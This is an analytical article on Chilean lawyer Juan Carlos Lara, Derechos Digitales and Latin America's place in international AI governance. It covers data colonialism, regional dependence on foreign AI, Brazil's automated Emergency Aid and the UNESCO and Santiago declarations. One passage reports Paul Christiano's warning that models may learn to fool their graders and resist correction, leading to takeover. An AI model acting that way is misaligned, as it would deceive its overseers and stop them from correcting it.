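# Juan Carlos Lara on Latin America and the Global South in international AI governance

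## Who Juan Carlos Lara is and what he says about the region's voice

Juan Carlos Lara, who signs his work J. Carlos Lara, is a Chilean lawyer. He and Jamila Venturini are the two executive directors of Derechos Digitales, a non-profit that defends human rights in digital settings across Latin America. They argue that Latin Americans have learned a good deal about how artificial intelligence affects people, but that this knowledge is rarely considered in the international forums where governments discuss AI. Their argument concerns AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how companies and governments build and use AI.

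In this debate, "Global North" means the richer and more powerful countries, and "Global South" means poorer or formerly colonised ones. The labels are loose, since people disagree about where China belongs, and Latin America, usually counted in the South, includes G20 members such as Brazil and Mexico. "Civil society" covers organisations that are neither government nor business, such as rights groups and community associations. Lara speaks from civil society, which matters for his argument because governments hold the votes in most international forums.

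### From research manager to co-director

Lara's background is in information law. He worked as a research assistant at the University of Chile's Centre of Studies in Information Law and advised public and private clients on intellectual property, according to *J. Carlos Lara*, an undated biography on the site of Necessary and Proportionate, a campaign for limits on state surveillance. When it was written, he managed the public policy and research team at Derechos Digitales. He had the same job in 2016, according to re:publica's *J. Carlos Lara*, a page from that year's Berlin technology conference.

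Lara was co-executive director by March 2023. Trinidad Jiménez and José Antonio Sanahuja give him that title in their prologue to *Derechos digitales en Iberoamérica*, by Ávila, Costa and colleagues, a volume from the Spanish foundation Fundación Carolina and the company Telefónica. Lara's chapter covers freedom of expression, disinformation and net neutrality (the rule that internet providers must not block or favour particular content), and has little bearing on AI governance. Three other contributors wrote the chapter on the ethics of AI. Lara still held the post in April 2026, when Wahnish (2026) published the organisation's staff list in *Anual Report 2025*, along with a letter that Lara and Venturini signed.

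Venturini is a Brazilian journalist and social researcher with more than 15 years in civil society organisations, according to her OECD speaker biography, *Jamila Rodrigues Venturini*. Readers can easily confuse Lara with a third colleague, Paloma Lara Castro, who directs public policy at Derechos Digitales and often speaks for it on AI.

The organisation dates from 2005 and has staff from more than ten countries. It publishes research and lobbies for policy changes. Wahnish recounts that in 2025 it challenged a new intelligence law before Ecuador's Constitutional Court, sent a UN expert a paper on AI in Latin American courts, and compared Latin American and European "sandboxes", in which developers test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. It also runs two funds for other human rights initiatives in the region. Its AI work goes back to 2019, when it began case studies on how Latin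 American governments use AI systems and how this affects people's basic rights, according to a submission on AI and human rights by two of its policy staff (Mantilla and Camacho, 2026).

### The argument of April 2025

The fullest statement of Lara's view on the region's voice is two paragraphs in an interview that he and Venturini gave to the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of groups working on internet rights. On APC's *artificial intelligence* page, the interview is dated 22 April 2025 and bylined Leila Nachawati. APC printed the answers as the joint words of both directors, so no sentence can be attributed to Lara alone. Derechos Digitales is a member of APC, and the interview is friendly. Nachawati did not ask for figures or examples on this point.

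She did ask how far Latin America's voice now carries in global debates on technology policy. The reply runs in four steps:

1. People often describe Latin America as a consumer of technology more than a producer.
2. That description overlooks the many technologies the region does produce, and its long history of critical thinking about technology's role in society.
3. Latin American civil society shows its maturity in international forums. It leads in several areas, among them the analysis of AI's effects and of data colonialism, the view that taking data from people and poorer countries for others' profit repeats colonial patterns of extraction.
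4. This leadership is "often invisibilised", because representation in international decision-making forums remains unequal.

The headline goes further than the text. It puts the region "at the forefront" of assessing the effects of AI and data colonialism, while in the body Lara and Venturini credit civil society, and only with leading "in several aspects". The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it also exposes a gap in the argument. If rights groups have the expertise and governments get most of the seats, a foreign ministry could win its country a seat in every forum and leave the rights groups as invisible as before. The fourth step covers unequal representation both between regions and between governments and everyone else, but doesn't separate the two problems.

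Lara and Venturini then briefly name three causes: "major barriers to participation", the uneven willingness of states and companies to address civil society's concerns, and the struggle of many of the region's own initiatives to keep going. They do not say what the barriers are, but a meeting of Latin American academics and activists in Rio de Janeiro in August 2024 gives some idea. Mendes (2024) wrote it up in *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, and Social Justice*, under Lara and Venturini's supervision. In the foreword, Fernanda Bruno, Venturini and Paola Ricaurte complain that debates on regulating AI advance on agendas and timetables "that are not always known". An organisation that learns late about an open consultation has in effect missed it.

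These causes need different remedies. A forum can remove barriers by publishing its calendar, paying for travel or reserving places, but this helps little if the governments and companies attending do not want to listen, and it does not help a project whose grant ran out the year before. Lara and Venturini say their organisation tries to support such projects and make them better known, which fits the two funds it runs. The interview contains no estimate of how many initiatives fold or why.

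### Expertise, seats and a hearing

Lara and Venturini argue that the region has expertise, that it lacks seats, and that its views go unheeded. They present these three claims as one, so a reader who accepts one may feel committed to the rest. But the claims need different evidence, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

To show that Latin American civil society leads in analysing AI's effects, someone would have to compare it with civil society elsewhere, for example by checking whether its researchers documented a harm first or whether researchers and officials in other regions cite and use its work. The 2019 case studies show an early start and sustained work. The widest data come from the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries and jurisdictions, 18 of them in Latin America. Nicolás Grossman and Gloria Guerrero write in their prologue to Mendes's report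 that the index found over 500 civil society organisations and more than 400 universities worldwide working on rights and AI. They add that non-governmental groups in Latin America were more active than governments in areas such as bias, gender equality, labour protection, and cultural and linguistic diversity.

That supports part of the claim, by showing that people outside government do much of the region's work on responsible AI. This is roughly what one would expect if Lara and Venturini are right about who has the knowledge. It does not show leadership, because the comparison is with the region's own governments, and people outside government would come out ahead even if both groups did little. The index also counts activity, which is weak evidence of the quality of the analysis. The project behind the index helped support the publication that reports these findings, so they are not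 independent.

The evidence that the Global South has too few seats in AI governance debates is mostly testimony, though this should be the easiest claim to check, since delegations, speakers and members of drafting groups can be counted by region and sector. In its *Intervention at UNESCO on AI Governance* (2026), Derechos Digitales, which has followed these debates since 2019, reports "a prominent lack of participation of Global South actors", especially civil society groups. Grossman and Guerrero record the same complaint from the Rio meeting, where participants said that actors from the North dominate the main forums of debate.

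The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 shows why a count would help. TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights group whose director was among the more than 1,000 people there, calls Latin America "largely absent" in its account, *AI Action Summit*, and contrasts it with a visible African Union. Chile, Brazil and Costa Rica attended, but TEDIC judged that they had minimal effect on the agenda. Derechos Digitales, in a statement quoted by TEDIC, said that most representatives came from Europe and North America. Yet by TEDIC's own list, twelve Latin American and Caribbean countries signed the final declaration, six on each day, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The region could have few representatives at the summit and still be well represented among the signatories, because a government may endorse a text that it had little part in writing. TEDIC also reports that critics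 faulted the drafting for leaving out civil society and academics, which would have shut out rights groups from every region, including the North.

Derechos Digitales takes part in many international meetings. The report by Wahnish lists the Paris summit, a digital rights conference in Taipei and a UN commission in Geneva among its events for early 2025 alone. ITU's *Defending Our Voice* (2025) describes a session it ran in Geneva that July on the obstacles to taking part. One organisation can have this access while most of the region lacks it, and its access may even be a symptom of the problem if organisers keep inviting the same group. But its presence does mean that the region's complaint cannot be only about being absent from these meetings.

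Whether anyone heeds Latin American views is the hardest of the three to establish. A researcher would need to trace a proposal from submission through the drafts to the adopted text, then ask whether the text would have been the same without it. Lara and Venturini come closest to doing this in their letter in the 2025 annual report. The letter discusses the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on internet and digital policy. They write that the outcome kept the multistakeholder model, in which companies, civil society, academics and technical experts take part alongside governments, and continued the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's open annual meeting on internet policy. Both were central demands of theirs, but many of the most ambitious proposals were left out.

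This is a more mixed picture than "invisibilised" suggests. It is also weak evidence of influence, since Derechos Digitales worked on the review within an international coalition, and the result doesn't show whose arguments counted. A better example involves Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on what users may post. The board reversed the removal of a political poem critical of Argentina's government after considering comments from Derechos Digitales and a partner group, so the link between submission and decision is easier to see. The case concerns only one poem, and the board had asked for comments. Still, it shows that some bodies do listen, which is what "uneven willingness" would look like in practice.

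### Influence by example

Lara's longest recent text under his own name is a chapter in the 2025 edition of *Latin America in a Glimpse*, a series in which Derechos Digitales reports on technology in the region, with a new theme each time. The 2024 edition was about how social movements think about, use and develop AI. The 2025 edition, by Venturini, Lara and colleagues, looked back over twenty years for the organisation's anniversary. Lara, Venturini and Lara Castro each wrote a chapter.

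Lara's chapter is a history of internet access. He writes that many countries still depend on infrastructure from outside and on business models that the North imposes, and that products sold as universal tend to push aside the region's own cultures, languages and needs. But he also describes cases where Latin Americans acted first. In 2010 Chile passed the world's first net neutrality law, after organised citizens campaigned for it. Mexico wrote internet access into its constitution in 2013. Indigenous communities in Mexico put up their own antennas and ran their own mobile networks in places commercial operators would not serve. He concludes from these cases that the region has been a "global laboratory" of rights connected with internet access, and that it can influence the rest of the world, "especially through example".

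Lara uses "laboratory" for experiments that Latin Americans chose to run, though the word is usually negative in this literature. In her introduction to the same edition, Catalina Balla, the organisation's communications director, writes of platforms trying out their business models on Latin Americans. After the Paris summit, Derechos Digitales warned that the region could become a testing ground for AI.

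The chapter matters to the argument about voice because legislators anywhere can copy Chile's net neutrality law without Chile having a seat on an international committee. If influence mostly spreads this way, unequal representation in forums is less of an obstacle than the interview implies, and the region might do better to pass good AI laws at home than to fight for seats abroad. Lara does not draw this conclusion, and his evidence would support it only weakly. He says that the Chilean law influenced others in the region but does not trace how. He admits that mobile plans with free data for selected services still breach net neutrality in practice, and that few countries have clear rules for community networks. The chapter touches on AI only through an article on digital colonialism cited in a footnote. A region that went first on net neutrality may not be able to do the same on AI, because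 Chile could bind the internet providers operating on its own territory, whereas the companies that build the leading AI models are almost all elsewhere.

### How much Lara has said himself

Lara has said little publicly about AI on his own. Besides the joint interview and the joint letter, he gave an interview to *El Hilo*, a Radio Ambulante podcast, about AI in Latin American policing. According to Wahnish's summary, the episode covered predictive policing and facial recognition cameras in Chile and called for robust regulation, which is more a domestic matter than an international one. A search found no columns, papers or talks by Lara alone on UNESCO's AI recommendation, the Santiago Declaration or the UN's AI processes, though some may exist, such as untranscribed talks at Spanish-language events.

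His colleague Lara Castro spoke for Derechos Digitales when the UN consulted interested groups in March 2026 on its new Global Dialogue on AI Governance (*Intervention at the Stakeholder Consultation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). Two other colleagues, Mantilla and Camacho, prepared the submission on AI and human rights, which Lara Castro reviewed. As co-director, Juan Carlos Lara presumably supports these positions, but they are the organisation's, and he shares the case about the region's voice with Venturini.

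## Concentrated AI power and the dispute over which risks come first

In the same 2025 interview with APC, Lara and Venturini said that when Derechos Digitales started in 2005, people went online mainly at desktop computers and spent their time on websites and blogs. Since then, they said, "a handful of powerful companies" have come to control the popular services for creating and finding content. They think it would be too easy to blame these companies for the rise of authoritarianism, but naive to ignore their part in it. They call the companies "ideological amplifiers", often aligned with authoritarian leaders, and point to the companies' inaction, opaque algorithms and business models that favour polarisation. They want legislation that makes the companies put human rights and democracy above profit, and answer to users instead of shareholders.

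Lara and Venturini were talking about platforms, and their argument needs some adjusting to fit AI. A social network is powerful because everyone's friends are already on it, whereas a company that builds AI models is powerful because few others can afford to build one as good. The kind of law Lara and Venturini want could cover both, but a competition remedy might not. Forcing a social network to connect with its rivals, for example, would not reduce the cost of training a model.

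### How dependence works

Lara and Venturini mention data colonialism in the interview without explaining it. Paola Ricaurte, a researcher at the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, explained it to the Argentine newspaper El Cronista in September 2024. She said that a few corporations extract personal data from the most vulnerable people much as they extract natural resources, and that Latin Americans are the raw material of this system. Bruno, Venturini and Ricaurte write in their foreword to Mendes's Rio report that AI also needs minerals, energy and water, and large numbers of people to sort and label data, many of them women and migrants in very precarious jobs. Some of the minerals lie in nature reserves or on land sacred to Indigenous peoples.

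The colonial comparison fits lithium better than data. Chile no longer has the lithium it exports, but a Chilean hospital still has its records after a company copies them, so Ricaurte's description of data as "the new oil" is misleading on this point. The hospital loses a say in how others use the copy and a share of what they earn from it. A policy of keeping data at home therefore does little for a country that lacks the computers and specialists to use it.

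Venturini, speaking without Lara, described dependence more precisely in November 2025 at a session of the region's internet governance forum in Córdoba, Argentina. According to the session record, LACIGF's *Inteligencia artificial local y contextual, alternativas para economías digitales sostenibles* (2025), she said that Latin America depends on a few northern companies for finished AI products and for the models its own developers build on. She also said that the region supplies precarious labour to train foreign models and sends out data, energy and raw materials that others turn into wealth.

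For a government, the first of these is the most immediate. The organisation's submission to the Organization of American States' rapporteur on freedom of expression, *Cuestionario de consulta sobre el impacto de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Mantilla and Camacho, 2026), gives two examples. Colombian prosecutors use an IBM system, Fiscal Watson, to link similar criminal complaints. Outsiders do not know exactly which data it uses. They also do not know how it works, mainly because IBM's intellectual property rights protect it. Brazil's national employment service matches workers with vacancies using AI tools adopted under a 2020 agreement with Microsoft. Mantilla and Camacho see a risk that Microsoft could influence the design of employment policy and obtain strategic data on the Brazilian labour market, though they do not show that it has done either.

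### The "Global North" in 2026

Pedro Vaca, the rapporteur who later received that submission, said in Rio in 2024 that the Global North monopolises AI development, according to Mendes. Spending figures largely support his claim. Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026) gives Bloomberg's total for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, including more than $1 trillion for Alphabet alone. The total includes energy and leases of up to 30 years, so it is not an annual budget. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports a Morgan Stanley figure of roughly $3 trillion for seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. That figure covers only off-balance-sheet commitments and excludes about $770 billion in debt and leases that appear on the balance sheets. The two lists of companies overlap, so the totals should not be added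 together.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. The best of these open-weight models are now Chinese. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led them on 3 December on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In a September 2026 column for Derechos Digitales, *Inteligencia artificial y autonomía digital*, Rafael Bonifaz names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as the main companies in commercial generative AI, along with a growing number of Chinese ones.

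"Global North" is too broad, since most European countries also buy their AI from American companies, and it leaves out China unless one counts China as part of the North. "A few companies in the United States and China" would be more accurate. Lara and Venturini's phrase about a handful of companies is still accurate, but the region may need to reconsider its choice of allies. On AI dependence, Brazil may have more in common with France than with China, which is a supplier.

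### Downloadable models

Bonifaz argues that people can run AI locally, keep control of their data and rely less on the big platforms. How far this works for a country depends on what it imports.

| What the country imports | What the supplier can do | What a downloaded model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Raise prices or stop selling | Nothing: the model still needs chips |
| Cloud computing | Change the terms or close the account | The country can move its model to another provider |
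| The model | Alter it, withdraw it or keep what users type | The country keeps its copy, but must wait for the next version |
| The finished application | Keep its workings secret | Officials can hire a local developer, who may be just as secretive |

Two speakers at the LACIGF session disagreed about what the region should do next. Rodolfo Avelino, a Brazilian computer scientist, said that its countries lack the computing capacity to develop advanced AI, and proposed regional networks and free software. Germán López Ardila, from a Colombian technology industry association, doubted that any other country would soon build as many data centres as the United States or China. He thought the region should use existing cloud services, alongside what Chile and Brazil are building.

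Open-weight models bring the two positions closer together. A ministry could run a downloaded model on rented machines and switch providers if the terms got worse. It would still depend on foreign chips, and on Moonshot or some other company choosing to publish its next model. But a company that rents out computers is easier to replace than one that trains leading models, so relying on the rental company instead would leave the ministry less dependent. Small models that run on an ordinary laptop would reduce its dependence further, though they are less capable.

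The local projects at the session were much more modest. Fundación Vía Libre, an Argentine digital rights group, helped develop EDIA, a tool for finding bias and stereotypes in language models. A project built around EDIA trained more than 300 secondary school teachers. The tool runs on a university server in San Francisco, in Argentina's Córdoba province. It helps people check models that others have made, which is probably the kind of control the region can get soonest.

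### What participants in Rio put first

The fullest list of AI risks in work associated with Lara is in the Rio report, which he and Venturini supervised. In it, Mendes recorded what the participants said. Vaca warned of AI-generated disinformation in elections, facial recognition that governments could use against dissent, and algorithms that further marginalise women, Black and Indigenous people and LGBT people. Others raised concerns about working conditions, mining and the energy use of data centres. The participants wanted human supervision of AI, a right to refuse its use and limits based on what the planet can bear. They also advised against using money from big technology companies to fund AI meant to serve the common good.

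Extinction and loss of control over AI are not among these priorities. The report dismisses both "apocalyptic" views of AI and "technochauvinist" ones, which hold that technology can solve every social problem, because neither leaves room for imagining other kinds of technology. Fernanda Bruno went further and said that AI hijacks the future, because its predictions help bring about what they predict and speculation about where AI is heading distracts people from the present.

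The organisers were digital rights, surveillance research and feminist AI networks, so these priorities reflect their fields. The participants were also less focused on the present than Bruno's remark suggests. They asked for funding over 10, 15 or even 20 years, and their principles included precaution, which people who fear an AI catastrophe also usually argue for.

### Brazil's Emergency Aid

The harms that worried them are easier to judge in a particular case, such as Brazil's Emergency Aid programme. The government created it in 2020 to give poor people cash for food and other necessities during the COVID-19 pandemic. A state bank released the application app on 7 April. More than 22 million people registered within 24 hours, and the first payments went out on 9 April. Dataprev, the state company that manages social security data, selected the recipients automatically by comparing applications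 with several government databases. According to Mantilla and Camacho, the programme reached 67.8 million people and was the largest of its kind in Brazil's history.

No human supervised the selection. Applicants the software rejected had no administrative appeal and had to go to court. Clarice Tavares, of the Brazilian research centre InternetLab, wrote for the US digital rights group EFF that this disproportionately affected people with inconsistent records. Someone whose former job was still listed as current in a database, for example, might have to go to court to get money for food. Applicants also had to confirm their identity by text message or other electronic means. Mantilla and Camacho point out that this requirement took no account of poor phone coverage among Indigenous people and quilombolas (members of communities descended from people who escaped slavery).

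The two accounts are not independent, because Tavares co-wrote the 2022 study for Derechos Digitales on which Mantilla and Camacho rely. Neither gives the number of people wrongly refused. The speed was a benefit, because officials could not have read 22 million applications in two days. But they could have let people appeal afterwards without delaying anyone else's payment, so speed does not excuse the lack of appeals, which was the worst fault.

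The case fits badly with data colonialism because Brazilian public bodies designed and ran the system. Brazil's control did not protect the people the system refused, and a poor country that owned all its technology could still treat its citizens this way. The system is also AI only in the broad sense that Mantilla and Camacho use, which includes any automated decision process.

### Whether the apocalypse is a sales pitch

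In an October 2026 column for Derechos Digitales, *Ni destructora ni salvadora, lo que hay en medio del mito*, Nicole Solano Chavarría sharpened the complaint about apocalyptic thinking. She writes that the big AI companies once promised AI would save humanity, and now people hear that it may wipe humanity out. Both stories present the technology as having a will of its own and an inevitable future, when it results from human decisions. She argues that companies gain from the image of an all-powerful machine because it inflates investors' expectations, helps the companies avoid responsibility and shapes regulation around the world. She wants people to ask who is behind AI and whose interests it serves.

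This is Solano's argument. Lara and Venturini do not mention extinction in their interview, and Lara does not appear to have written about it. But other Latin American columnists were making similar points that autumn. Espino (2026), in *El discurso de la IA*, accuses Elon Musk, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and others of wanting to be prophets of AI's future to avoid answering for what their companies do now. In Chile, El Mostrador's column *¿El apocalipsis sirve para vender la IA?* (2026) warns that rules meant to protect people could strengthen the companies that already dominate the business. That is plausible for any rule that requires expensive testing from everyone, since Alphabet can pay for tests that a Chilean start-up can't afford. It is much less plausible for a rule that covers only the largest models, which small companies do not train.

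Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). His reason for alarm does not depend on anyone's sales. Companies train models by rewarding high scores, which a model can earn by doing what people want or by fooling whoever grades it. Christiano is concerned that models are learning to fool the graders. A capable enough system with that habit would have reason to stop people from correcting it. His argument starts from companies' decisions about training, which is where Solano also puts the responsibility, and does not require a machine with a mysterious will.

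Latin America has its own reasons to take the warning seriously. A catastrophe of this kind would reach the region even though hardly any of the companies that could cause it are there, and its governments would have little power to stop it. Nobody could reverse a takeover, whereas courts can correct some present harms, for example by ordering the state to pay a benefit it wrongly refused. If Christiano is right about the timing, a government that deals with present harms first may not have time to prevent a takeover. Even a much smaller chance than he estimates would justify some effort. But his estimate is one expert's judgement, and nobody can check it the way they can check whether a benefit office allows appeals.

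Solano's account of motives also does not easily explain who is giving the warnings. *El apocalipsis antes de la IA y las gramáticas de la extinción* (Stillo Mello, 2026) recounts for Uruguayan readers how Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 9 September 2026 and accused both companies. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), he warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither company was acting responsibly. A month later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to quit the leading companies. A call for employees to leave is unlikely to be marketing for their employers. Where Solano describes the companies' turn from utopia to apocalypse, she links her mention of the end of the human species to an *El País*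 article about an Anthropic researcher's resignation, so her example of the industry's story is a man who left the industry.

She could reply that a sincere warning may still help the companies, since investors who hear that AI could take over the world also hear that it is very powerful. That is a better argument, but it doesn't address whether the warning is true. It also applies to reassurances, because companies can profit just as well from telling regulators that there is nothing to fear. Espino's position that we should listen to the AI chiefs without blindly accepting what they say is easier to defend.

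### Where the two agendas meet

The two agendas conflict. A law that applies only to the most powerful models would not have covered Emergency Aid, and a right to appeal benefit decisions would not affect how companies train those models. A region with few specialists and little time in international meetings has to choose which agenda to work on first.

They disagree more deeply about open-weight models. Bonifaz sees downloading a model as a way to become less dependent, while people who fear a takeover or a large-scale attack worry that nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded. Limits on publishing the most dangerous models would leave Latin American users more reliant on the American companies that keep theirs private. Such limits might still be worth having, but this added reliance gives the region's governments a reason to ask for something in return, such as guaranteed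 access. The limits need not cover small models like those a school or clinic might use.

Some rules would address both kinds of risk. Another Chilean column, El Mostrador's *El falso dilema de la IA* (2026), makes the general point that people can admire what AI does for science and medicine and still demand effective rules against its most dangerous consequences. The participants in Rio wanted regulation based on levels of risk, so one law could cover both a takeover and facial recognition cameras, with different duties for each. They also heard that only 43 of the countries in the Global Index on Responsible AI had any form of impact assessment. A duty to assess a system before using it would have given Brazilian officials a chance to notice the missing appeal process, and could give a developer reason to hold back a model that cheats its graders.

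The clearest overlap is a right of inspection. The Argentine group ODIA sued the city of Buenos Aires over a facial recognition system used to search the streets for fugitives, and a court ordered the city to disconnect it, partly because it lacked transparency. ODIA's Tomás Pomar told EFF that even after the ruling, the manufacturer refused to show the datasets and other parts of the system. An independent tester checking whether a leading model deceives the people grading it could meet the same refusal. A law that overrode trade secrecy for qualified inspectors would help in both cases.

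## What UNESCO's recommendation and the Santiago Declaration have achieved

Latin American governments already share a good deal of language about transparent and accountable AI, but none of it would have forced the manufacturer in Buenos Aires to open its datasets. Much of it comes from the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted in 2021. Latin American and Caribbean ministers built on the recommendation in the Santiago Declaration of October 2023. Neither text is legally binding, so they can only have an effect through national laws and policies or through positions that the region's governments defend together.

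### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO chose a non-binding text before drafting began. According to its *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo* (2019), the Executive Board noted that no internationally accepted ethical framework covered all uses of AI and concluded that UNESCO should prepare one as a recommendation. UNESCO can also draft conventions, which bind the countries that ratify them. A recommendation needs no ratification, and a government that does not act on it breaks no treaty, though governments are supposed to report to UNESCO on what they have done about it.

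The recommendation's mild form probably helped it to pass. In all, 193 countries have approved it, and the Spanish edition, UNESCO's *Recomendación sobre la ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2022), dates its adoption to 23 November 2021. It asks governments to apply principles such as proportionality, non-discrimination, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability.

UNESCO also offers two tools for putting the principles into practice. The Readiness Assessment Methodology examines a country's laws, social conditions and other capacities, and produces a plan of action. The Ethical Impact Assessment examines a particular AI system. Muñoz (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial*, names thirteen countries and territories in the region that had used the readiness assessment, including Brazil, Mexico, Cuba and Jamaica. Victor Muñoz was the Colombian government's first chief information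 officer and is now a consultant.

The thirteen assessments are the Recommendation's most concrete result in the region, but a government can identify its gaps without fixing them. The impact assessment is closer to what Brazil's Emergency Aid needed, but UNESCO can only supply the method, and officials don't have to use it.

The Recommendation also warns about inequality between countries. The ministers in Santiago repeated the warning, with a footnote crediting UNESCO, that AI can "aggravate existing divisions and inequalities within countries and between them". Latin American critics of AI dependence raise the same concern. But the Recommendation is non-binding, so it does not oblige a country with large AI companies to share computers, money or expertise with a country that has none.

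### What the ministers signed in Santiago

Chile's science ministry, UNESCO and the regional development bank CAF organised the meeting on 23–24 October 2023. The ministers' text, the Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades' *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), has no list of signatories, so the usual figure of 20 rests on press reports. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023) names twenty countries, from Argentina, Brazil and Mexico to Saint Lucia and Suriname. Mediabanco (2023) counted eighteen at the opening, so perhaps two delegations arrived late. If the list of twenty is right, thirteen of the region's 33 independent countries did not sign, among them Panama and Bolivia. (The UN's regional commission later held a digital conference that produced its own Declaration of Santiago, which is a different text.)

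The ministers wrote that AI created for the region urgently needed to take account of its cultures. They wanted Latin Americans to take part in research and development, "not only as mere producers of raw data" or of low-value manual labelling, which is close to the complaint about data colonialism. A footnote credits the passage to a declaration that AI researchers in the region made in Montevideo on 10 March 2023, seven months before the ministers endorsed these ideas. This is better evidence that governments listened to people outside government than anything Lara and Venturini offer in their interview, although those people were academics, not rights groups, and the passage commits no government to anything specific.

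The ministers also made a version of Lara and Venturini's point about unequal representation, writing that developing countries "have been absent or not well represented" in the global governance of technology. The ministers meant governments, whereas the complaint Derechos Digitales took to UNESCO in 2026 was especially about civil society.

The Santiago process partly fits that complaint. Mediabanco reports that companies, academics, legislators and civil society groups were at the opening, and the ministers promised to involve such groups in national policy. But the negotiations were between countries, led by Chile's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry. Governments took a similar approach a year later with their first joint plan, the *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean* (2024). Member countries chose the projects by consulting one another, and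 other groups could help carry them out "under the leadership of national governments". A rights group that disagreed with the choice of projects would have joined after it was made.

The governments made modest commitments in Santiago, the firmest of which was to set up a working group. They promised to take UNESCO's principles and tools into account. They also agreed to begin analysing the need for new legal frameworks, which a country could do for years without passing a law, and thought it advisable to promote shared computing capacity.

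### The promised council

The group's task was to prepare an Intergovernmental Council on Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean. The ministers asked Chile to call a meeting in the first half of 2024, and each government agreed to name a contact official. The ministers described the purpose as strengthening the region's capabilities within the framework of the UNESCO Recommendation. They mentioned no budget and no power over governments or companies.

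| Summit | Decision on a regional body | Chair | Outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago, October 2023 | A working group will prepare a council | Chile | Governments will consider asking UNESCO and CAF for two years' help |
| Montevideo, October 2024 | The working group is a permanent forum | Uruguay | UNESCO and CAF offer technical and financial help, with no amount given |
| Santo Domingo, June 2026 | The working group is a permanent coordinating body | Dominican Republic | UNESCO and CAF back the process |

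Neither the second summit's *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024) nor the roadmap that ministers approved there mentions the council. OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), which summarizes what the third summit decided, does not mention it either. The council almost certainly does not exist. The working group still exists, and the Dominican Republic chairs it for 2026–2027, according to DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

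The lack of a council may not be a major loss, because the purpose ministers gave it would have had it doing much the same work as the current group. Its main advantage would have been higher rank. Contact officials can prepare a joint position, but they need ministers to adopt it, and the ministers meet as a group only at the summits. In Montevideo, the ministers agreed to hold a summit every year, but the next one took place twenty months later in Santo Domingo, where they again agreed to hold annual summits.

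The lack of money and powers is a bigger problem. The first roadmap listed eleven products, nearly all due within a year, and most were studies, guides or workshops. They included a method for designing AI regulation, a study of racism in the use of AI for public security and a study of demand for high-performance computing. UNESCO and CAF were to help pay for them, but the roadmap includes no amounts. In Santo Domingo, the ministers credited the first roadmap with progress on "regional instruments" and described the new roadmap as a move from planning to implementation. The OECD summary does not list which of the eleven products were completed.

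The 2026–2027 roadmap covers the same five areas: governance and regulation, skills and work, vulnerable groups, the environment, and infrastructure. It also has a 12-month horizon. Governments plan a regional group of specialists on AI and disinformation, a playbook for responding to incidents, an open course on gender and AI, and a regional standard for data infrastructure. Some of this could be useful quickly. For example, a small country's electoral authority could contact the specialists if a fake recording of a candidate appeared two days before a vote.

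SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) reports that Federico Lecumberry, a machine learning professor in Uruguay who did not attend, welcomed the work on disinformation but objected that the word "sovereignty" was missing. In Montevideo, governments had described the first roadmap as a way to strengthen the region's digital sovereignty.

In November 2026, Ibero-American governments, including those of Spain and Portugal, agreed in Madrid to create an AI alliance for cooperation on data, language models and computing. Members have to contribute in money or in kind, according to Europa Press' *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026). ABC Color's *Iberoamérica crea una alianza para impulsar una inteligencia artificial propia* (2026) reports twenty participating countries and voluntary contributions of up to 500,000 euros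 a year. If that limit applies to each country and all twenty paid the maximum, the alliance would have 10 million euros a year, which would pay for useful datasets in Spanish, Portuguese and Indigenous languages but not for training a model to compete with the leading ones.

The alliance differs from the Santiago council. Its remit is mostly building and sharing technology, and Jamaica, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and Suriname all signed in Santiago but do not belong to the Ibero-American conference. But the alliance has a rule on contributions, which the Santiago process still lacks after three years.

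### Shared principles and enforceable rights

The case for agreeing on principles first starts from the region's weak bargaining position. The European Union can set conditions for AI companies because they want to sell to its 450 million people. Honduras can't do that, and even Brazil would find it hard, but governments in that position can still agree on what they want and argue for it together. Etcheverry made this case in Santiago, when the UN was about to present a proposal on AI governance. She told reporters it would be "historic" if the region could arrive as a bloc, since it had not been part of such conversations before.

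Soft language also lets governments that disagree on most other issues sign the same text, as Cuba, El Salvador and Brazil did in Santiago. In August 2024 ministers from seventeen countries and territories went further in the Cumbre Ministerial Latinoamericana y del Caribe's *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024), pledging to seek coordinated positions on AI in international forums.

Countries can easily leave a bloc held together this way. Argentina and Paraguay signed in Santiago and took part in Cartagena, yet ABC Color reports that both stayed out of the alliance in Madrid. At the leaders' summit two days later, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, dissociated his country from the AI agreements altogether, according to Europa Press' *Líderes iberoamericanos rechazan la "coerción" en la región* (2026). Argentina did not have to withdraw from anything or face a penalty. Binding rules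 would have made leaving harder, but a government like Milei's would probably not have accepted them.

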